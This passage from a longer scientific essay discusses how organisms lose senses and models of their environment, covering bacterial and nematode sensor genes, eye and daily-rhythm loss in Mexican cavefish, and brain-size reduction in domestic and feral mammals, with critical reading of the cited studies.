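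Comparing parasites with *C. elegans* probably makes their losses look larger than they were. Thomas and Robertson found more genes in *C. elegans* than in two close relatives for most of the receptor families, so some of its 1,300 receptor genes may be recent additions. A parasite that kills pine trees has 10 to 20% as many receptor genes as *C. elegans*, but *Genomic Insights into the Origin of Parasitism in the Emerging Plant Pathogen* could not establish whether the parasite had lost genes or other worms had gained them. Filarial worms have also gained extra copies in some receptor families. The parasites' ranking by number of receptor genes is therefore better evidence than the gap between any of them and *C. elegans*.

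### Dependence or changing conditions?

Dependence on another organism does not always lead to a loss of sensing. *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus* swims to another bacterium, such as *E. coli*, enters the space between the prey's inner and outer membranes, and grows there by consuming it. Its genome is smaller than that of *E. coli*, but Galperin found that it has almost twice as many histidine kinases and four times as many chemotaxis receptors. *Bdellovibrio* needs its prey for food and shelter, but the prey soon dies and *Bdellovibrio* must find another.

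If dependence were what reduced sensing, *Bdellovibrio* and hookworms should have few sensors and free-living microbes should have many. The range of conditions that an organism meets over its whole life fits the cases better:

| | Narrow range of conditions | Wide range of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on another organism | Few sensors: *Buchnera*, filarial worms | Many sensors: *Bdellovibrio*, hookworms |
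| Lives free | Few sensors: *Sulfolobus*, vent Campylobacterota | Many sensors: *Sulfurimonas gotlandica* |

A host can still reduce sensing by making conditions steadier. The aphid protects *Buchnera* from much of the variation outside, but not from heat or from some of the variation in the aphid's diet. *Buchnera* still responds to both, though with few genes. On this view, an organism loses a sensor when external maintenance removes the variation that the sensor detected.

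*Wolinella* does not fit this pattern. It has the highest index in the census, yet it lives in the supposedly constant rumen. The rumen may vary in ways that matter to *Wolinella* and not to *Mannheimia*. But researchers seldom measure how much a habitat varies for the organism living there, and they sometimes infer that it is steady partly because its inhabitants have few sensors. That reasoning would make the pattern true by definition. The aphid experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the temperature themselves.

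Galperin's counts also leave out one-component systems, some of which bacteria use for prediction. When *E. coli* meets lactose, for example, one-component regulators prepare it for maltose. A bacterium could lose this ability without any change in its index. *Buchnera* has lost most of its one-component regulators too, so it probably has little machinery left for such predictions, though we cannot tell from gene counts whether its free-living ancestor made any.

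## Eye loss in cave animals

Cave animals have no host or keeper and must feed themselves, often where food is scarce. They have still lost eyes, pigment and, in at least one species, a daily rhythm. Their losses therefore show what can happen when a kind of information stops being useful, rather than when someone else takes over an organism's upkeep.

Much of the evidence comes from the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a river fish a few centimetres long. Blind, pale populations live in 33 known caves in north-eastern Mexico and can still breed with the sighted surface fish. Older studies estimated that the cave populations were two or three million years old, but Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues (2024), in *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, report that most recent estimates fall between 20,000 and 200,000 years.

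### An eye that forms and then degenerates

A day after fertilisation, a cavefish embryo has a lens and the beginnings of a retina. Both are only slightly smaller than those of a surface fish, although the lower part of the retina is missing. The lens cells begin to die at about 40 to 42 hours, according to *Lens apoptosis in the Astyanax blind cavefish*. In *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, Rétaux and Casane (2013) describe how retinal cells form and die in large numbers, the eye stops growing, and the adult is left with only a small cyst beneath the skin.

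Transplants showed that the lens sets off this decline. When Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and William Jeffery put the lens of a surface fish embryo into the eye of a cavefish embryo, the cavefish grew an eye, so its retina can still respond to a healthy lens. When they put a cavefish lens into a surface fish embryo, the surface fish's eye degenerated.

But the cavefish with restored eyes apparently could not see. In an ordinary cavefish, the light-sensitive ends of the photoreceptor cells never form, and the eye only briefly makes opsins, the proteins that absorb light. Rétaux and Casane take this as evidence that the visual system has faults beyond those in the lens.

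The lens seems to die because of changes in Hedgehog, a signalling molecule that helps lay out the embryo's head. Cavefish embryos produce Hedgehog over a wider area, and embryos of the surface-dwelling form also lose their lenses and eyes when they receive extra Hedgehog. The same change turns some cells that would have formed the lower retina into part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.

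Rétaux and Casane suggest that the embryo starts an eye that it later destroys because the cell movements that begin the eye also shape the forebrain, and an embryo without them would die. The early eye's survival is therefore not evidence that it is still useful for seeing. Other cave vertebrates, including a blind salamander and a Somalian fish, also begin with normal eyes.

### Sighted young from blind parents

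Blind cavefish from different caves can have young that see. Milius, in *Seeing Again*, describes how Richard Borowsky crossed such fish and tested their young by holding them still in a thick gel and rotating stripes around them, which a fish that can see follows with its eyes. At just over a week old, 39% of the young passed this test when their parents came from Molino and Tinaja, two caves about 100 kilometres apart, but none passed when their parents came from Tinaja and nearby Curva.

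This happens because different genes are faulty in different caves. *A Fishy Way to Discuss Multiple Genes Affecting the Same Trait* (Smith, 2012) compares it to two deaf parents having a hearing child. If one parent has two broken copies of gene A and the other has two broken copies of gene B, each child inherits a working copy of both genes. If both parents have only broken copies of gene A, none of their children inherits a working copy of it. The hybrids usually lost their sight as they grew, so the working copies made up for only part of the damage.

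Many researchers took such results to mean that the cave populations had gone blind independently. Policarpo and colleagues now think that the Molino and Tinaja fish descend from a single cave population, because they share disabling mutations that surface fish lack. Eyes may have begun to shrink before that population split, and the faults that differ between the caves may have arisen later.

A common origin would also explain why crossing Pachón and Chica cavefish does not restore the very young embryos' response to light. Surface fish embryos have this response, but those from both caves lack it. *Development of the Astyanax mexicanus circadian clock and non-visual light responses* treats the shared loss as a remarkable case of two separate populations changing in the same way. If the two populations share an ancestor, they may simply have inherited the same fault. The 33 blind populations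 would then represent far fewer than 33 independent cases of eye loss, although many other species have also lost their eyes in caves.

### What an eye costs in the dark

Eyes use a lot of energy, so even a useless eye can harm a cave animal, though Darwin could not see how. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated that vision takes 15% of the resting metabolism of a 1-gram surface fish. The share falls to 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. A young fish would therefore save the largest share of its energy by losing its eyes.

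A vertebrate retina uses about 50% more oxygen in the dark than in the light, because its receptor cells have to keep up an electrical charge until light arrives. These cells also replace about a tenth of their light-sensitive discs every day. Protas, Conrad and colleagues (2007) use these figures in *Regressive Evolution in the Mexican Cave Tetra, Astyanax mexicanus* to answer an older objection, that an eye takes little more energy to make than the tissue that would replace it. They argue that keeping the eye running takes more energy than making it.

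A saving of 5 to 15% increases the number of offspring only if food limits how many fish survive and breed. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few studies have tested whether food is scarce in the Mexican caves. Breder, who had long watched these fish in caves, doubted that food was scarce, although conditions may have been different when the fish arrived.

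An electric fish provides a further argument against the idea that cave animals lose their eyes to save energy. A cave-dwelling species of *Eigenmannia* has lost its eyes but still senses its surroundings with an electric field, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that the fish has enough food and probably lost its eyes through neutral mutation. But an electric sense works in the dark, so even a hungry fish could benefit from keeping it to find food while losing eyes that don't help.

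### The direction of gene effects

Protas and colleagues looked for signs of selection in the fish's DNA. They crossed surface fish with blind fish from Pachón cave, bred a second generation of 539 hybrids, and mapped the stretches of DNA that affected the eyes, the pigment cells and the feeding structures. At all 12 stretches that affected the eye or lens, the cave variant made it smaller. Thirteen stretches affected the number of pigment cells, and the cave variant reduced the number at eight of them and increased it at five.

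They concluded that selection had shrunk the eyes, while drift or pleiotropy had reduced the pigment. But random mutations tend to shrink eyes. If nine in ten do, there is a 28% chance that all 12 variants would shrink the eye without any selection. The argument therefore depends heavily on comparison with the pigment cells, an example of a trait that selection has not consistently pushed in one direction.

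Pigment may be a poor comparison, though. Many fish adjust their colour to match what they see around them. According to *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus cave*, losing vision makes the fish release a pigment hormone continuously, which darkens them. A variant could therefore increase pigment by damaging the eye. In the 2007 cross, hybrids with smaller eyes tended to have slightly more pigment cells on three of the four measures, which fits this idea. The uniform effects on the eye are still evidence for selection, but the contrast with pigment is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

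### Why sighted immigrants matter

Another argument for selection is that floods wash surface fish into the caves. These fish bring in gene variants for normal eyes, which should keep the cave population sighted unless something removes them. In *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) calculated how strong selection for blindness must be to overcome this influx.

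Suppose *k* genes affect the eye equally, and *q* is the frequency of the blindness variant of each gene in the cave. A fish with only blindness variants has a fraction *s* more offspring than a fish with none. Selection then raises *q* by about (*s*/2*k*) × *q*(1 − *q*) per generation. If a fraction *m* of the adults come from the surface, where the variant has frequency *Q*, immigration lowers *q* by about *m*(*q* − *Q*). The two balance when

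*s*/*m* = 2*k*(*q* − *Q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

If blindness variants make up half of the copies in the cave and almost none on the surface, this gives *s* = 4*km*. With the 12 stretches that Protas and colleagues mapped, *s* must be 48 times *m*. If one adult in 1,000 is an immigrant, immigration lowers *q* by 0.0005 per generation when *q* is one half. Selection can offset this only if fully blind fish have 4.8% more offspring than fully sighted ones.

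Without selection, only new mutations can replace the blindness variants that immigration dilutes, so immigrants would have to be rarer than mutations. If one copy of a gene in a million mutates per generation, a cave with 1,000 fish could receive only about one immigrant every 1,000 generations. Estimates for the Mexican caves are far higher, with immigrants making up 0.01% to 1% of the population per generation. To overcome that much immigration, blindness would need a selective advantage of about 0.5% to 50%.

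The upper end of this range is hard to believe. For blindness variants to reach 90%, the advantage would have to be five times greater still. In the caves with the most immigration, blind fish would then need more than three times as many offspring as sighted ones. Laboratory experiments have found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in the dark, and Cartwright and colleagues think an advantage of the required size should have been detectable.

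Sighted fish may leave a cave instead of dying in it. They may swim towards the light at the entrance while blind fish stay behind, an idea credited to Lankester. If this removed 2% of the sighted fish per generation, it would have the same effect on the cave population as a 2% advantage for blindness. By the 48-fold rule, it could balance immigration of about 0.04% without any other selection. On this explanation, selection favours the loss of eyes even if eyes use no energy.

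The argument also applies only to caves that receive immigrants. Policarpo and colleagues found seven disabling mutations in fish from Curva cave, and every fish they tested had only the disabled copies. They take this as evidence that the cave is completely isolated. In such a cave, neutral mutations could accumulate without surface fish diluting them.

*Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* adds that several cave populations, but not surface fish, show signs of selection in genes linked to eyes, pigment and sleep. It also argues that drift alone is unlikely to explain why so many distantly related cave animals lost the same traits. This second argument is less persuasive because every dark cave relaxes selection on eyes, which would also produce repeated loss.

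### Vision genes decay slowly

Policarpo and colleagues searched the genomes of 47 Mexican cavefish from four caves for mutations that disable genes for vision and light detection. Among 86 such genes, they found small disabling mutations in only four, and every cave population still had working copies of all four. Larger deletions had damaged three more genes, all for opsins not used to form images. If neutral mutation had blinded the fish by destroying their vision genes, many more of those genes should be broken.

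So the fish are blind although most of their genes for seeing are intact. The decay of these genes is more likely to be a result of blindness than its main cause. The small amount of decay also fits a recent origin. If mutation disables one in a million copies of each gene per generation, neutral mutation should eliminate about three of the 86 genes in 40,000 generations and 28 in 400,000. At two generations a year, as in the laboratory, those periods are 20,000 and 200,000 years.

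Cave fish already show signs of relaxed selection. Across the genome, 512 genes have disabling mutations that are absent from surface fish, and vision genes were over-represented among these in some tests. In Toro cave, where surface and cave fish often interbreed, fish with more disabled gene copies had smaller eyes (correlation −0.91). But a fish with more cave ancestry will have both, so the correlation does not show that these mutations shrink the eye.

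Older cave lineages have had more time to lose such genes. The amblyopsids, a family of North American fishes, lost their eyes in caves at least four times, and Brownstein and colleagues infer that their vision genes decayed over millions of years. Rétaux and Casane describe earlier work that found separate disabling mutations in the gene for rhodopsin, the opsin used in dim light, in at least three amblyopsid cave lineages. Where the gene still worked, it had accumulated unusually damaging changes. The family's ancestors were already adapted to dim light, so selection on vision may have weakened before they entered caves.

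In the cave loach *Triplophysa rosa*, selection has weakened on genes used mainly for pigment, while other functions have protected the remaining pigment genes. Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations in the cave loach and a surface relative. For genes used mainly for pigment, the ratio averaged 0.547 in the cave loach and 0.251 in the surface relative. For pigment genes with other functions, the averages were 0.246 and 0.186, which is not a significant difference.

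A mutation that removes 21 amino acids from the loach's *mitfa* protein probably had a large effect on its colour. The *mitfa* gene controls many other pigment genes, and in zebrafish tests the shortened protein was much worse at restoring pigment than the normal version. The gene was more active in the cavefish than in the surface fish, so measuring its activity alone would not have revealed the defect. Knowing that the mutation affects colour does not tell us whether it spread by selection or by drift.

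Selection and neutral decay can therefore both explain eye loss, for different genes and at different times. Selection may have spread a few variants that stopped the eye from growing, and once the eye was gone, selection no longer preserved the genes that only an eye uses. Rétaux and Casane propose this order for the Mexican cavefish. On this view, finding many broken vision genes in an old cave species is weak evidence about why its ancestors first went blind.

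### Senses that improved

As Mexican cavefish lost their sight, their other senses improved. They have more taste buds than surface fish and, according to *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity*, larger olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that process smell. Fish in one cave have larger smell organs than surface fish and respond better to chemicals. Many cavefish swim towards vibrations, which helps them find food that drops onto the water's surface. They detect the vibrations with neuromasts, small organs in the skin that respond to water movement, and have more of these around the eye socket than surface fish.

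These gains might have caused the eye loss through pleiotropy. Extra Hedgehog adds taste buds and enlarges the jaws but also kills the lens, so selection for better feeding could have shrunk the eyes. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* makes a similar case for attraction to vibrations, based on two genome regions that affect both this behaviour and eye size.

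But Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish may facilitate the evolution of an adaptive behavior*, replied that such overlap does not establish that a single gene affects both traits. Extra Hedgehog also did not give surface fish more neuromasts around the eye or make them swim towards vibrations. In the 2007 cross, six of the 12 stretches of DNA that affected the eye or lens overlapped with stretches that affected feeding structures, but the other six explained much more of the variation in eye size. None of the 12 contained a Hedgehog gene, although a gene in one of them might still control Hedgehog.

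Richards, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Cave evolution on repeat*, found that different cave populations had reused the same genomic regions, but that different traits did not share regions. This counts against pleiotropy as a general explanation for the cavefish's changes, though pleiotropy may still account for some of the eye loss.

Losing the eye does not by itself make a fish better at feeding. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae are independent from eye loss*, found that young cavefish caught more prey in the dark than young surface fish. But among hybrids, those with smaller eyes had no advantage. Removing the lens from surface fish also showed that eye development was not the main reason for the difference.

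### The lost daily rhythm

Surface fish use more energy by day than by night. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) tested whether cavefish do too by measuring how much oxygen the fish used over a week (*Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*). Each fish swam against a steady current, so that changes in activity would not hide changes in metabolism. They discarded the data from the first 36 hours, when the fish were settling down.

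With 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, surface fish used 27% more oxygen by day than by night. In constant darkness, they still used 15% more during the hours that would have been daytime, although the rhythm weakened from the third day. Pachón cavefish showed no rhythm in constant darkness. After adjustment to a body weight of 5 grams, cavefish in darkness used 323 joules a day, 27% less than the 442 joules surface fish used in the light-dark cycle.

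Moran and colleagues attribute this saving mainly to the loss of the rhythm, but by their own figures, that loss seems to explain less than half of it. If the surface fish had kept to their night-time rate all day, they would have used about 396 joules. Losing the daytime rise would therefore save 46 of the 119 joules, and the rest comes from the cavefish's lower rate at night. The samples were also small, with six cavefish and eight surface fish, and the difference in daily energy use was statistically significant only when both groups were in constant darkness.

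The surface fish's rhythm meets the definition of an environmental model. It continued without light, so it was not just a response to light, and it prepared the body for the time of day when these fish normally feed and move about. The cavefish seem to have lost this preparation. Their clock may have stopped, it may no longer control metabolism, or there may be nothing to set it to the right time.

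The clock itself appears to have changed. *Repeated evolution of circadian clock dysregulation in cavefish populations* reports that the internal clock and the way light sets it are disrupted in several cave populations, and that many genes have lost some or all of their daily rhythm. Policarpo and colleagues found a disabling mutation in the clock gene *per2* in every fish from Molino and a different one in some fish from Tinaja. *Cave adaptation drives coordinated transcriptional remodeling across diverse cell types* compares adult brains and also reports changes in the regulation of daily rhythms.

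The Somalian cavefish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* shows why an apparent lack of daily rhythm needs careful testing. Its clock does not respond to light, and two of its genes for light detection have mutations. But when researchers fed it at regular times, both its activity and its clock genes followed a daily rhythm. The fish has lost a sensor that once set its clock, but the clock can still predict meals. *Life in a dark biosphere* notes that few studies have shown a complete absence of rhythms in any cave animal, and that some of these tested only light.

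Moran and colleagues deliberately fed their fish at irregular times before the experiment and gave them no food during it. Their results therefore show that Pachón cavefish no longer anticipate day and night, but not whether they could learn to anticipate regular meals. The model the fish lost was also narrow, and it had become wrong. In a cave, it would prepare them for a daytime that never comes, much as the link from lactose to maltose prepared laboratory *E. coli* for maltose they never received.

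Cavefish still model their surroundings to some extent. In 2004 Theresa Burt de Perera reported that blind cavefish swam faster after she changed the order of the landmarks in their tank, as they do in unfamiliar places. To notice the change, they must have remembered the old order, although they could sense only nearby landmarks.

### Applying the four checks

Cavefish fail the first check because no host or keeper maintains them, but they are a useful comparison. If a kept animal or an endosymbiont loses a sense that is useless in its surroundings, the surroundings alone may explain the loss.

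On the second check, the eye is a sensor, though losing it also leaves the brain's visual areas with much less to do. The daily rhythm is the better example of a lost model. The third check is the cause of the loss, which remains uncertain for the rhythm. The energy saving suggests that selection favored losing it, but no experiment has shown that cavefish without the rhythm have more offspring than cavefish with it. For the eye, selection probably acted first and neutral decay followed.

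A cavefish still has to find food and mates in the dark, so it needs information about its surroundings as much as a surface fish does. It gets that information from other senses, and selection appears to have improved several of them.

Caves also differ from life under a keeper's care because food is scarce there. Saving energy helps a hungry fish more than a well-fed one, so if selection to save energy drove these losses, a reliable food supply would weaken that selection. A keeper who feeds an animal may therefore remove one reason for it to lose an organ that uses a lot of energy, even while making the organ less necessary.

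## Brain size and problem-solving in domestic animals

Unlike cave animals, domestic animals have a keeper who feeds, shelters and protects them. Most domestic mammals have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives. This could be the best biological evidence that animals lose models of their environment when others provide for them. But researchers disagree about how large the reductions are and what caused them, and an animal with a smaller brain is not necessarily worse at predicting its environment.

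### How researchers compare brains

Researchers either weigh the brain or measure the space inside the skull, by scanning the skull or filling it with beads. Larger animals have larger brains, so researchers then correct for body size. Brain size *B* rises with body mass *M* roughly as *B* = *kM*^*b*, where the exponent *b* is less than 1. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope *b*. Researchers usually fit one line to the wild animals and another to the domestic ones. If the lines are parallel, the vertical gap between them gives the reduction. A gap of 0.12 in base-10 logarithms, for example, means that domestic brains are 24% smaller at any given body mass.

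The result depends heavily on the exponent relating brain size to body size. This exponent is about 0.6 or higher across mammal species, but often nearer 0.25 among adults of one species. Suppose a domestic breed weighs half as much as its wild ancestor. From body size alone, an exponent of 0.6 predicts a brain 34% smaller (0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66), and an exponent of 0.25 predicts one 16% smaller. If the breed's brain is actually 25% smaller, it is 14% larger than the first prediction and 11% smaller than the second.

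The exponent matters just as much for Darwin's lop-eared rabbits, which had 15% more skull capacity than wild rabbits but weighed two and a half times as much. Their skull capacity is 34% less than expected for their weight with an exponent of 0.6, but only 9% less with an exponent of 0.25.

Livestock also carry extra muscle and fat, which can make an unchanged brain look small relative to the body. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* points out that when domestic animals have less brain mass for their body mass, the cause could equally be heavier bodies or smaller brains, and that brain and body measurements alone cannot show which. It reports that ferrets, cats and dogs have neither smaller brains nor fewer neurons than expected from other species at their body mass. Their brains could still have shrunk if their ancestors had unusually large ones.

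Some researchers measure body size as an animal's weight without its guts, fat and fur. Others use a skull measurement, such as skull length or the width of the foramen magnum, the hole through which the spinal cord passes. Skull length can underestimate body size in domestic animals that have evolved shorter snouts.

The wild ancestor is often unavailable for comparison too. The wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct, so researchers use modern wolves instead. Przewalski's horse, the usual stand-in for the ancestor of domestic horses, belongs to a lineage that split from theirs at least 38,000 years ago.

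### The evidence from different species

Many reviews take their figures from a 1988 paper by the zoologist Dieter Kruska, which mainly summarised earlier studies, many of them in German and hard to obtain. *The mammalian brain under domestication* (Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) reviews the original studies. It evaluates 62 works, 34 of which tested for a change in total brain size, and adds new measurements of pigs, goats, llamas and alpacas. The table shows some of the results.

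| Animal | Reported reduction in relative brain size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 18–41% | Studies corrected for body size in different ways |
| Dog | 29% | Ancestral wolves are extinct |
| Cattle | 26% | Only 13 skulls of the extinct wild ancestor, the aurochs |
| Sheep | 23–24% | One wild sample may descend from early domestic sheep |
| Cat | 18–24% | Only six wild cats in the comparison of brain mass |
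| Horse | 14–16% | Przewalski's horse is not the ancestor |
| Llama | 15% | Few difficulties; the ancestor, the guanaco, still exists |
| Alpaca | From 7% smaller to 17% larger | Extensive interbreeding with llamas |
| Guinea pig | 12–16% | Uncertain which wild cavies were the ancestors |
| Laboratory rat | 6–17% | Result depends on the measure of body size |
| American mink | 0–20% | Studies contradict each other |
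| Laboratory mouse | None | Mixed ages and incomplete reporting |

The estimated change in alpaca brain size depends on the method. Brain mass corrected for body mass gave a reduction of 7%, while braincase volume corrected for foramen magnum size gave an increase of 17%. In llamas, both methods gave a reduction of about 15%.

Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that brains generally shrank under domestication, although the individual figures contain errors. This seems reasonable, because most of the species show reductions and several of these reductions hold up under more than one method. The evidence is much weaker for any exact percentage, including the 30–40% that reviews often give for pigs.

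### Dogs

The 29% figure for dogs comes from a 1978 comparison of 448 dogs with 78 wolves. *Evolution of relative brain size in dogs* (Garamszegi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2023) used data on 159 breeds and confirmed that dogs have smaller brains than wolves relative to body size. It also found that breeds genetically further from wolves have relatively larger brains than breeds closer to wolves, so some of the reduction may have reversed.

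Researchers in one study expected larger brains in herding, sporting and working breeds, but found no link between a breed's function and its brain size. *Breed function and behaviour correlate with endocranial volume in domestic dogs* (2024), which used 1,682 dogs from 172 breeds, found a link in the opposite direction. Toy dogs had the largest braincases for their body size. According to Scimex's *Smart dogs, small brains*, working dogs had the smallest, and highly trainable breeds also had small ones. Relative brain size still correlated with body size in this study, so the correction for body size may have left small dogs looking large-brained. Neither study suggests that a breed's brain size predicts how well it performs a demanding job.

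#### When dogs' brains shrank

Cucchi, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, compared the braincases of 22 prehistoric dogs and wolves with those of more than 160 modern ones. Two of the prehistoric animals, about 35,000 and 15,000 years old, were "protodogs", or possible early dogs. Their brains were no smaller than those of wolves from the same period, and the older one's was slightly larger for its body size. But by about 5,000 years ago, dogs in western Europe had brains 46% smaller than those of wolves.

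The 46% difference in brain volume seems to be uncorrected for body size. ScienceAlert's *We now know when dog brains shrank* reports that the researchers also compared brain volume with skull length, and that by this measure the Neolithic dogs resembled modern terriers and toy breeds. But Balcarcel and colleagues describe an earlier finding that braincase volume and skull length scale differently in dogs and wolves, so skull length is a poor way to correct for body size.

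Smaller bodies could explain much of the difference in brain size. Allowen Evin, quoted by the University of Exeter, dates the first detectable decrease in dogs' skull size to between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago. If the Neolithic dogs weighed a third as much as wolves, and brain size scales with body weight to the power of 0.6, their smaller bodies would account for a 48% reduction in brain size, which is more than the whole difference. With an exponent of 0.25, they would account for a 24% reduction, leaving the dogs' brains 29% smaller than expected for their size.

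#### Comparison with other canids

Factors other than domestication can also give canids small brains. In *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, Garamszegi and Kolm (2024) used data on 25 kinds of canid to predict the dog's brain size from its body mass and its place in the family tree. They repeated the test with 11 ancient breeds, because modern breeds may have changed since domestication. Eight had brain sizes within the predicted range, while the Akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow had significantly smaller brains than predicted.

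The average ancient dog had a brain about 21% smaller than expected for a canid of its body size. The common raccoon dog, a wild species, was a clear outlier, with a brain about 44% smaller than expected. It is the only canid that hibernates, and Garamszegi and Kolm suggest that long periods without food may prevent a large brain from evolving. Dogs still have smaller brains than wolves, but a wild animal that feeds itself can have an even smaller brain for its size than a dog.

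Total brain size can also hide changes in individual parts of the brain. *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* (Barton, Smaers and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of 72 modern-breed dogs with scans of 13 premodern dogs, a group that includes village dogs and ancient breeds. The modern dogs had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in perception, learning and planning, and a smaller amygdala, which helps process fear. Measurements of the cortex predicted trainability, and measurements of the amygdala predicted fearfulness. The comparison did not include wolves, so it does not show that modern dogs have a larger neocortex than their wild ancestors, but it suggests that breeders have enlarged parts of the brain while people continued to feed and protect the dogs.

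### Animals that return to the wild or grow up in captivity

Feral animals descend from domestic ones but live without keepers, so they can show whether brains become larger again when animals have to look after themselves. Wild animals raised by people show how much captivity can change a brain within one lifetime.

In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) measured the braincases of 92 adult pigs and wild boars. Mainland domestic pigs had braincases 18% smaller than those of wild boars hunted in France. The paper's text treats this difference as not statistically significant, but one of its tables gives a significant result for German landrace pigs after correction for body size (*p* = 0.008). The correction was weak because it used the width of the foramen magnum, which explained only 15% of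 the variation in braincase volume.

Feral pigs in Australia, whose ancestors have lived there for up to about 200 years, had braincases 14% smaller than those of wild boars. Cucchi and colleagues had expected the pigs to regain larger brains in a challenging environment. They suggest that drought and lack of food made the pigs' brains shrink further, although the feral pigs did not differ significantly from domestic ones. Feral pigs on the Galápagos also had brains no larger than those of domestic pigs, but other researchers have found larger brains in feral pigs on Sardinia.

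To test the effect of captivity, researchers caught wild boars at six months and raised them until they were 25 months old, some in a 3,000-square-metre enclosure and others in a 100-square-metre stall. Their brains grew equally well in both. As adults, they had braincases 6% larger than those of hunted boars, but the difference was not significant. Cucchi and colleagues had predicted smaller brains, because captive boars don't have to find food or defend territory. They suggest that rich food, an enriched enclosure and contact with keepers may have made up for the lack of these demands. The experiment did not test captivity from birth.

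Mink seem to be the clearest case of brain size recovering in feral animals. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, measured 292 skulls from wild mink in North America and from farm and feral mink in Poland. They divided braincase volume by the cube of skull length. By this measure, braincases were 23% smaller in farm males and 29% smaller in farm females than in wild mink of the same sex. Feral mink had braincases only 7–8% smaller than those of wild mink.

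The farm mink had larger braincases than wild mink, by 14% in males and 17% in females. They came out as relatively small because braincase volume was divided by the cube of skull length, which assumes that the brain grows in proportion to the body. If body mass rises with the cube of skull length, farm males weighed about 50% more than wild ones. Their braincases should then be 28% larger if brain size scales with body mass to the power of 0.6, or 11% larger if the exponent is 0.25. At 14% larger, they were about 10% smaller than the first prediction and slightly larger than the second.

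As Pohle and colleagues explain, feral mink evolved smaller bodies while their braincases stayed about the same size. Farmers had bred for large pelts, and that selection ended when the mink escaped. The mink's brains may therefore have changed very little, both on farms and after the escape.

Dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs and have lived wild in Australia for thousands of years, provide weaker evidence. *The Australasian dingo archetype* found that one dingo's brain was 20% larger than that of a domestic dog of similar size, but this comparison involved only two animals.

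### Why the brains became smaller

Relaxed selection is the usual explanation for smaller brains in domestic animals, but damaging mutations accumulate slowly. If 1,000 genes affect brain size and mutation damages one in a million copies of each gene per generation, each copy of the genome acquires an average of one such mutation every 1,000 generations. Dogs have had about 5,000 generations since domestication, assuming three years per generation, while fur farmers have bred mink for only about 100 generations. New mutations could explain part of the reduction in dogs but almost none in mink. Drift in small herds can act faster on existing variants, but it should enlarge brains about as often as it shrinks them.

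Selection for loss could have acted much faster. The studies of cavefish showed that the brain uses a lot of energy, and *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication* (Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2022) proposes this energy use as one reason domestic animals' brains shrank. Regular feeding should weaken this selection, but breeders can strengthen it again by choosing animals that grow fast or have many young.

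The evidence for this is mixed. Berkshire pigs, bred for meat, had braincases 12% larger than those of traditional landrace pigs, although the difference was not statistically significant. Garamszegi and colleagues found no link between brain size and litter size in dogs.

#### Selection for tameness

Breeders may also have reduced brain size by selecting tame animals. Balcarcel and colleagues report that the amygdala has shrunk more than other parts of the brain in most domestic species, and that aggressive cattle breeds appear to have larger brains than docile ones. Cattle that have more contact with people also tend to have smaller brains. The cattle findings are correlations across breeds that differ in many other ways.

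Experiments that select only for tameness are better evidence. *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition and affects fear memory* describes one in which researchers bred the wild ancestor of the chicken in two lines, one for low fear of people and the other for high fear. After ten generations, the less fearful birds had smaller brains for their body size, and the brain stem made up a smaller share of the brain. They also got used to a frightening but harmless stimulus more quickly. Selection had favoured this change in behaviour, so it was not the loss of an unused ability.

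Selection for tameness doesn't always shrink the brain. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding fur-farm foxes for tameness in Siberia, and his colleagues later bred a second line for aggression towards people. In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues published scans of 30 male fox brains from the tame line, the aggressive line and ordinary farm foxes. The tame foxes did not have smaller brains. Both selected lines had more grey matter than the ordinary farm foxes, and many of the same regions were enlarged in both.

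#### Food and upbringing

Food and upbringing can change brain size without evolution. Cucchi and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory rats raised in stimulating surroundings had larger brains, and in which lions and tigers kept in captivity for generations had smaller ones. But upbringing alone cannot explain the difference in brain size between dogs and wolves. *The Australian dingo* describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 crosses between wolves and poodles. First-generation hybrids had brains of intermediate size. In the second generation, about 30% had brains similar in weight to those of wolves or poodles. One would expect this pattern if the difference is largely inherited.

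Both selection and relaxed selection could have contributed to the reduction in brain size, and how much each contributed probably differs between species. Selection has stronger experimental support, because researchers have watched it change brains within a few generations. Nobody has shown that relaxed selection caused the reduction in any domestic species.

### The dispute over a domestication syndrome

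Besides being tame, domestic mammals often have white patches, floppy ears, shorter snouts and smaller brains, a combination many researchers call the domestication syndrome. If these traits have a common cause, selection for tameness may have shrunk brains through pleiotropy, whether or not the animals still needed large ones.

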